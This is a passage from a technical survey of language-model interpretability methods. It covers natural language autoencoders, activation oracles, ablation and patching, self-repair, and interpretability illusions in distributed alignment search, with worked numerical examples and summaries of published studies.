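If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The initial training typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8. This improvement takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. A finished NLA also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

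To test whether the NLA's descriptions are related to the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model most often rhymed with "mouse" or "house". The method worked about half the time, and some of the completions were garbled. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

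The push might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used to choose a number. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model may have responded to the edit as it would to a new instruction, so the test doesn't show that the original activation was a belief about rewards. The result was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

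The descriptions contain many false details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, describes one that quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that was not in the text. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues measured these errors in four NLAs that Anthropic had released. One language model answered questions about the source text using only the description, and another compared each claim in the description with the source.

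| Model that the NLA describes | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

Both columns can be right, because a description can identify the subject of a passage but get the details wrong. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was correct that the passage was about someone's real name, but it listed the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The check may also be too strict for some purposes, since it could count a true statement about what the model was going to write next as unsupported by the text so far.

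Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also turns activations into text, but it answers questions instead of writing an open description. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several models on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about hidden instructions given to the model, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, or tasks in which the oracle had to predict the words before or after the activations it was shown. An activation oracle has no reconstructor to check whether an answer contains enough information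 to recover the activation.

One test of the oracle used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever using it. The word wasn't in the prompt, so the oracle couldn't find it by reconstructing the prompt. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Good scores mean less when the answer is in the prompt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader could.

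An oracle is more convenient when a researcher knows what to ask, but the question also suggests an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible guess even if the activation contains no such information. An NLA that mentions Russian unprompted gives stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes in wording shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often guess wrong and don't indicate when they are unsure. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the free-text answers from one set of oracles were too generic to check.

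When an activation oracle answers that a concept is absent, that is also weak evidence about the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts that are present in the activation.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

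An NLA's descriptions can be false without increasing its squared error. If both halves swapped the words "French" and "German", the verbaliser would describe every French text as German, and the reconstructor would turn "German" back into the activation for French. The error would be the same as without the swap, although every statement about either language would be false. The initial training makes this swap very unlikely because it pairs activations with summaries of real texts. It offers much less protection against false statements about a model's motives, because the starting examples for those were only Claude's guesses.

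Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions contained private codes by paraphrasing them, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information isn't hidden in odd wording. However, these tests wouldn't detect a consistent swap of meanings, because a faithful paraphrase of a false statement is still false.

Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a description has to pick out an activation for the reconstructor, but can do so without explaining what the activation does. For example, a description might link an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and add that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor, the second could be false or missing without making the reconstruction worse.

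The training objective can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). With no description, the reconstructor might output (1, 0), and its squared error would be 0, 4, 2 or 2, which averages 2. The correct description "horizontal" rules out half of the activations, leaving only (1, 0) and (−1, 0). But the same output then has an error of 0 or 4, which still averages 2, and no other vector of length 1 does better.

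The evidence on how far these possibilities affect real NLAs is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the text from descriptions and found that, on average, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one, though the effect was too noisy to identify which claims were true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although they had expected the average difference to reduce it. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that false or unsupported claims and writing defects increased along with reconstruction quality.

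Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released NLA's reconstructor, which turns descriptions back into activations, to test how well descriptions matched activations. In all 320 comparisons, the correct description produced a reconstruction closer to the original activation than a description from another conversation did. Another language model then changed a single claim in each correct description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The unaltered description produced the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance.

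This evidence is weaker than it looks because Denamganaï assumes the original descriptions are true. The NLA was built on Qwen2.5-7B, and Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from the released NLA for that model were unsupported or contradicted. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, where no judge could do better than chance.

Changing the training helps to some extent. Lek and colleagues gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trained it to remove the noise using the description. In the four-way example, a noisy copy of (1, 0) may lie equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The description "horizontal" then identifies (1, 0) as the original, so it earns a reward. On three models, this training kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

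In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the verbaliser activations from many layers as input. In a short final phase of training, they also had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but when they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

Their results also show that an unreliable description can still be informative. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. But after the first fifth of the main training, the descriptions became less useful for dating books and for identifying the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

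Rewarding true claims requires a way to check them. A judge can check claims about the text by reading it. There is no comparable record of why a model did something, so to check a claim about that, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

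## Removing and replacing activations to test causes

Most causal claims in interpretability rest on interventions, which compare a normal run with one in which an activation has been changed. If y is the output for input x, the effect of setting activation A to a new value a′ is

effect = y(x, with A set to a′) − y(x)

The network recomputes everything after A, so the effect includes whatever the later layers do in response.

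The researcher must choose both the new value of the activation and the measure of the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. Components add to the residual stream, so each tends to shift this difference by a fixed amount, but its effect on a probability depends on the starting point. With two possible answers, adding 2 to the difference raises the right answer's probability from 27% to 73% if the difference was −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it was 4. However, if a model strongly favours the wrong answer, almost any damage to the model will improve the logit difference, so it's worth checking the two scores separately.

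### Three ways to remove a part

Suppose a neuron's activation is 11 on true statements and 9 on false ones, and later layers compute output = activation − 10, where a positive output means "true". On a true statement the output is 1.

Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, and the output becomes −10. That is ten times as strong as the network's normal signal for "false", so the researcher has in effect replaced the neuron's information with a strong wrong answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes an exception for units that are normally at zero, such as sparse autoencoder features.

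Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average activation over many inputs. If true and false statements are equally common, the average is 10 and the output is 0, as we would expect from a network with no information either way. But the average may not be a sensible state. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations all lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, a combination the network never produces.

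Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random. The neuron therefore always has a value it could really take, in this case 11 or 9. But the output stays at 1 for half the draws and flips to −1 for the other half, so the researcher has to average over many draws. Resampling also assumes that a value from one input makes sense alongside the other activations from the original input. If they don't fit together, the network ends up in an unnatural state.

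### Patching in both directions

Activation patching takes the replacement from a second prompt that differs from the first in a chosen way. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one layer's output replaced by the saved output from that layer. The researcher then checks how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer shows which ones handle the landmark. It doesn't show which ones detect that the sentence is in English or that the answer is a place, because both prompts share those features. To find the layers that handle language, the researcher would replace the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

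Patching can go in two directions between a clean run, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted run, which does not. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one to see whether the behaviour returns. The two tests can give opposite answers, so they are not interchangeable.

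Suppose the output is max(a, b), with a = b = 1 in the clean run and a = b = 0 in the corrupted run. The table also shows the minimum and the sum for comparison.

| Intervention | State (a, b) | max(a, b) | min(a, b) | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupt a in the clean run | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupt both in the clean run | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore a in the corrupted run | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

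When the output is the maximum of two equal parts, removing either part changes nothing, removing both gives zero, and restoring either one brings back the full output. A researcher who only used noising, one part at a time, would conclude that neither part matters, while one who only used denoising would conclude that each part produces the behaviour by itself.

The two researchers agree on the facts. Corrupting a in the clean run and restoring b in the corrupted run both produce the state (0, 1) and the output 1. This looks like no effect when compared with the clean run's output of 1, but like a complete recovery when compared with the corrupted run's output of 0. "Necessary" therefore means necessary while everything else is intact, and "sufficient" means sufficient while everything else is corrupted.

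The results are reversed with the minimum, where noising reveals both parts and denoising reveals neither. With the sum, both methods reveal both parts. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this for circuits built from AND gates (like the minimum), OR gates (like the maximum) and gates that add.

In 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstration that a large language model behaves like the maximum, with fully redundant parts that are all active at once. Effects in neural networks usually add up, in which case removing any one part has some effect. However, researchers had already found backup parts that matter only once another part is gone. Because testing every combination of parts is infeasible, Mueller recommends both removing active components and activating inactive ones.

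### How to judge a circuit

Researchers use these interventions to support claims that a circuit carries out a behaviour. They usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A circuit is faithful if it still behaves like the full network after researchers ablate everything outside it. It is complete if it also responds like the full network when researchers remove the same parts from both. It is minimal if it contains no unnecessary parts.

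In the max(a, b) example, a circuit that contains only a is faithful, because its output is 1, and it is minimal. But it is not complete, because removing a changes the circuit's output to 0 while the full network still outputs 1. Adding b makes the circuit complete, but then b looks unnecessary, since removing it alone changes nothing. A fair test of minimality therefore has to check whether b matters after removing other parts.

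The historical test case is a circuit in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues described in 2022. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The attention part of each layer consists of several units called heads, and three heads, known as name movers, copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the score for the right name normally exceeds the score for the wrong one by 2.57, and that removing all three name movers changes this gap by only 0.28, or about 11%. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

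A circuit without the backups can therefore be faithful to the intact model and still wrongly predict what happens when someone removes the name movers. To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the max(a, b) example, removing b has an effect of 0 while a is present and 1 once a is gone, whereas removing an irrelevant part has an effect of 0 both times. Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring parts individually in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

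Their ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best ranking based on the intact model. Its average precision was 0.557, where 1 is perfect. With only 8 backups among 141 candidates, even a good ranking can have many wrong heads near the top. Adding the heads they found to the incomplete circuit lowered its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. The method works only if the researcher already knows which main parts to remove.

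A circuit can also score well when it is incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that some heads consistently push against the right answer. A circuit that leaves them out can appear to recover all of the model's performance, or more, even if it also misses half of the heads that help.

Another problem is deciding which connections to keep when testing a circuit. A circuit is often a list of connections, but many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component on the list. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with keeping only the listed connections, for 75 circuits in five small language models. Keeping the extra connections raised the circuits' measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. When the difference is that large, a high score may be due more to the extra connections than to the circuit.

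### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality concern which parts matter, but a researcher usually also has a theory of what each part does. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests that theory too. The researcher states what information each connection carries. The test then replaces each activation with one from a different input that agrees on this information but may otherwise differ. If the theory is right, the replacements discard nothing the network uses, so its performance shouldn't change.

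Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of the second word, where a neuron detects the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace". The usual test would corrupt everything except these connections. Causal scrubbing would also replace the values passed along them. It could take the head's output from a run on "Nobel committee" and the neuron's other input from a run on "lasting Peace". Neither prompt contains the full phrase, but if the theory is right, the model should still predict "Prize". If the head's output also depended on the second word, the prediction would probably get worse, and the theory would fail the test even though it named the right parts.

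This is a stricter test, but passing it is weaker evidence when the theory is less specific. A theory that says an activation depends on the entire input allows no replacement except the original activation, so it can't fail the test. A researcher who looks only at average performance can also miss errors that cancel out.

### Compensation after ablation

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found backup behavior similar to that of the backup heads in GPT-2 small in a seven-billion-weight model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated the model's layers on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let the rest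 of the network respond.

For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than its direct effect would suggest, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information. In the paper's examples, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. For middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The paper's figure of 92% for layer 23 is the share of variance explained, so it measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the score it restored.

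Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model also has backups and was trained without dropout. It is still unclear why a network should be robust to damage that never occurs in use.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the effect of removing single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the network made up for more than it had lost, and its prediction improved.

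Part of the apparent self-repair is a side effect of rescaling. Before the output step, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the final residual stream is (4, 3), and its first number determines the score of the right answer. Its length is 5, so the score is 4/5 = 0.8. Now remove a component that had added (1, 3). The stream becomes (3, 0), its length falls to 3, and the score rises to 1, even though the component had supported the right answer. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, a figure they consider only a rough guide. Another part comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. If the head adds 1 and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the net loss is only 0.3.

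They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that it is this kind of counteraction. They describe any change to an activation as a dose,

λ = (v − m) / (c − m)

where c is the activation's normal value, v is its new value, and m is the midpoint between its normal value and its value on a matching prompt with the opposite answer. For the neuron with values 11 and 9, a true statement has a dose of 1, the midpoint has a dose of 0, and the value for a false statement has a dose of −1. Their claim is that a later component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line,

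contribution = k + γλ

with k and γ fixed. If γ is negative, the component works against the signal from the earlier one. Take k = 1 and γ = −1. The contribution is 0 in the intact network, 1 when the signal is gone and 2 when it is reversed. This component would look like a dormant backup that switches on after an ablation, although it follows the same rule throughout.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect. Of the 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the response to intermediate doses fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91 across models). In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed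 such a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

Other evidence also suggests that the compensation is present before any component is removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that later layers correct earlier ones several times on nearly every token in ordinary runs. But a single explanation for all self-repair is a broad claim, and it still rests mainly on one true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose associated words related to truth or falsehood, so the share with negative slopes may differ elsewhere. The lines also stop fitting at doses well beyond −1.

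Compensation makes circuits harder to find, but if a head has a large effect and the network makes up for 70% of it, the remaining 30% is usually still easy to see. Compensation also means that when removing a part has little effect, this is only weak evidence that the part does little in the intact network.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers have used causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact, such as that the Colosseum is in Rome. They add random noise to the tokens that name the subject, here "Colosseum", until the model no longer answers "Rome". They then restore the original activations one at a time and note which ones bring the answer back. An editing method can then change the weights at that location, which would seem to be the place to change the fact if tracing has shown where it is stored.

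Mueller cites a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that the places with the largest effects in such tests are not the best places to edit. This could happen if one layer turns "Colosseum" into an internal code for Rome, and a later layer turns that code into the word "Rome". Restoring the code would bring the answer back, so tracing would point to the first layer. But an engineer who wants the model to answer "Paris" could change either layer. Which edit is better depends on what else each layer is used for, which tracing doesn't measure. Changing the second layer, for example, would also make the model place the Vatican in Paris. Mueller suggests that missed causes may also contribute. If the model has a second route to the same fact, editing the first may not be enough.

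Causal tracing can correctly identify which activations restore an answer and still be a poor guide to editing the model. A successful edit at some layer also doesn't prove that the fact was stored there.

### When the choice of ablation changes the conclusion

Makou and colleagues nearly reported an effect that depended on their ablation method. They studied models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and searching separately with rare and common tokens gave circuits with different connections. When they added the connections found only for one frequency range to a shared core, accuracy improved 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more in that range than in the others. Under resample ablation, this advantage was statistically significant in all five models, which suggests that the network uses slightly different mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

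Under mean ablation, the advantage wasn't significant in any model. Under zero ablation, it was at most 1.2 points and changed sign in two models. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence by itself, because that method left the larger models near chance, where a difference would be hard to detect. Mean ablation left the circuits working, with accuracies of 14 to 68%, so its result is stronger evidence. Makou and colleagues conclude that the resampling probably produced the apparent specialisation.

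Whether a circuit works can also depend on which activations replace those outside it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selected circuits by replacing everything outside them with activations from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation instead, its circuits for one programming task had an accuracy of 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third. Even a good circuit may therefore perform its task only while the rest of the network is held at particular values.

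The dose formula helps explain why the methods disagree. For the neuron with values 11 and 9, zero ablation on a true statement gives a dose of −10, far outside the natural range of −1 to 1. Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0, but individual doses can be much larger in magnitude. Suppose the neuron's activation is 10.6 on one true statement and 10.4 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 10.5 and each value is 0.1 from it, so setting the neuron to its overall mean of 10 gives a dose of −0.5/0.1 = −5. Choosing an ablation method therefore doesn't fix the dose, which varies with the activations on each prompt.

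Using several interventions on the same activations can reveal such problems. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a language model to play chess with latent thoughts, the unwritten intermediate steps that Aswal and colleagues also studied. The model made legal moves 48% of the time before the final reinforcement learning stage and 61% afterwards. Replacing the thoughts with one fixed vector, or with noise of a similar size, made no measurable difference. Removing them did slight damage. Replacing them with exact zeros reduced legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% afterwards.

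Replacing the model's thoughts with a fixed vector or noise destroys their content as thoroughly as replacing them with zeros, but does no harm. This model therefore does not depend heavily on what its thoughts contain. The collapse must come from the zeros themselves, presumably because the model never encountered anything like them in training. A researcher who had tried only zeros would have wrongly concluded that the model depends heavily on the content.

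## Interventions that put a network into states it never reaches by itself

Even activations copied from a real run can put a network into an unnatural state if they don't fit with the ones left in place. The risk is greatest when a method searches for what to copy.

### Swapping one direction between two runs

Copying single neurons can miss a feature that is spread over many of them, while copying a whole layer brings in much else. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a direction and swaps only the value along it. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h_base and h_source are the activations in two runs, the swap is

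h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

If a base run has activations h_base = (1, 2), a source run has h_source = (5, 4), and v = (0.6, 0.8), then the values along v are 2.2 and 6.2. Replacing the base value with the source value adds 4v to h_base, which gives (3.4, 5.2). The result has the source run's value of 6.2 along v and keeps the base run's value of 0.4 along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). Researchers call this an interchange intervention. To swap several directions at once, they multiply the activations by a learned matrix, swap some of the resulting numbers and multiply by the matrix's inverse.

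To find v, the researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following. For the sentence about Mary and John from the previous section, one candidate algorithm determines whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the other name. If its first step had given the opposite result, it would have output "John". Training adjusts v, but not the network's weights, to maximize the probability that the network gives the algorithm's predicted answer after the swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on new pairs of inputs that produce the predicted answer.

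This procedure rewards the right answer regardless of how the network produces it. Neither the training nor the score measures whether the network could reach the new activations on a real input.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a swap can leave the natural distribution. Suppose a network has two activations and its natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. One natural state lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc because its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 1.41r. Most pairs are less extreme. When two states are picked uniformly at random from the disc, about one mixture in ten falls outside.

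Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem entirely. In such a box, each activation can take any value in its range regardless of the others. This is unlikely in a trained network because activations tend to be correlated.

Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence in real language models. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far, on average, the points of one cloud must move to form another. They tested DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and a method that adds the difference between two groups' average activations. All three produced states that were further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other.

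Some of this divergence is harmless because it does not affect the next computation. If a layer uses only the sum of two activations, adding 3 to one and subtracting 3 from the other does not change the layer's output. In general, a change d has no effect on the output of a layer with weights W if Wd = 0. Such a change is harmless for claims about the layer's output, but not for claims about what each activation contributes to the sum.

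Divergence is pernicious when it opens a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations that feed three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if its units add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. To turn a B state into an A state, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

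| State | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

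The change works both times, but it turns the first B state into an A through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who saw only the network's answers would count this as evidence about how the network recognises A.

Such a change can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, whose score is unit 3 plus a number from the context, minus 1. After the change, A's score is 0.25. If the context number is 0.6, C scores 0.1 and the network still answers A. If it is 0.9, C scores 0.4 and the network answers C. On natural inputs unit 3 is zero, so a context number of 0.9 would never produce C. A researcher would have to test every context to rule out such side effects.

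### A direction that works without being used

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a very small network to show that a swap along a direction can give exactly the right answer even when that direction plays no part in the normal computation. The network takes a number x, computes the hidden activations (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and although it would change with h₂, h₂ is always zero, so only h₃ carries x to the output.

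The swap can also be done along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h₃. For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their values along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activations. The new state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. For any base x and source x′, the state becomes ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is x′.

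Swapping h₁ alone leaves the output at 1, because nothing downstream uses h₁. Swapping h₂ alone also leaves it at 1, because h₂ is zero in both runs. Swapping along the combined direction changes the output because it turns a difference in h₁ into a change in h₂. DAS would give this direction a perfect score, although h₃, the activation that normally carries the answer, still holds the old value.

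Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. They trained DAS on an MLP layer between the heads that detect the repeated name and the name-mover heads that copy the right one. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. The layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the neurons' activations have no effect on its output. They also trained DAS on the residual stream at the same depth.

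In the table, the lead is the correct name's score minus the incorrect name's score. Removing more than 100% of the lead puts the incorrect name ahead on average. For the residual stream, the "ignored part" is the part that the name movers don't read.

| What the swap copies | Lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
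| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The effect of the direction in the residual stream hardly depends on the part of it that the network ignores, and Makelov and colleagues consider this direction a real signal. The direction in the MLP layer loses most of its effect without its ignored part, and copying the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. They call the MLP result an interpretability illusion.

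They expect the illusion to be common, because any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream should have what it requires. They found such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. In a larger GPT-2 model, swaps of this kind could make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and for each swap there was a small edit of the weights that had nearly the same effect. This would explain why an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

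### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the same test can label a network's real route an illusion. They apply it to h₃, the real route in the small network. The output 2h₂ + h₃ doesn't change if h₃ rises by 2 while h₂ falls by 1, so part of the direction (0, 0, 1) has no effect on the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this remainder in the swap formula moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5.

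That result depends on a choice of scale. The remainder is shorter than 1, and Makelov and colleagues' code stretches remainders back to length 1. If we do that here, the swap moves the output all the way to 5. The false direction's remainder does the same, because both remainders point along (0, 2, 1), the only direction that affects this output. Without the stretching, the false direction keeps 40% of its effect and the real one 20%, so the test cannot identify the false direction in this network with either scaling. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer's output has 768 numbers instead of one.

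Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They consider the search a failure because the direction it found flips only 4.2% of answers, while DAS reached about 85% in their own work on another model. They add that the right name's lead over the wrong name can shrink a lot without any change in behaviour. If the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, with the rest on the wrong name, half the lead is gone. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that several components often share a signal, and that three components that each removed half the lead would change the answer. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is harder to answer. That search trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction only had to produce one particular answer.

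Both groups accept the measurements but disagree about how to describe the MLP layer. Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment and got about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. The MLP layer might carry two signals that always cancel unless the swap separates them, and Wu and colleagues would regard that as a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it implausible in layer after layer. They also concede that the choice of description is arbitrary in the small network, because the false direction takes the role of h₃ when the coordinates are rotated. In a real network, such a rotation would have to mix numbers that different components compute. Makelov and colleagues have the better case about how GPT-2 chooses the name on real inputs, because copying everything in the MLP layer from the other run doesn't move the answer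 towards the other name.

### Planted pathways

It is hard to measure how often swaps succeed for the wrong reason, because in a real network nobody knows which successes are genuine. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models. Each planted unit computes

ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP layer, u is a direction and b is slightly larger than u·x on any of the benchmark's prompts. The unit is therefore zero on all of those prompts, and it fires only if an intervention pushes the state further along u than they ever do. To find out whether a success depends on the planted units, Liu and Chen repeat the intervention with the units switched off. If the answer changes back, the success came through a planted pathway.

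The prompts test whether a verb agrees with its subject ("The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are") and whether a pronoun matches a person ("The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he"). Liu and Chen used four kinds of pathway. In the simplest, new units write directly to the residual stream. Another pushes one existing neuron and a third pushes 64, and both can drive neurons outside their normal range. The hardest kind to detect spreads its push over 128 neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only the combination is unnatural.

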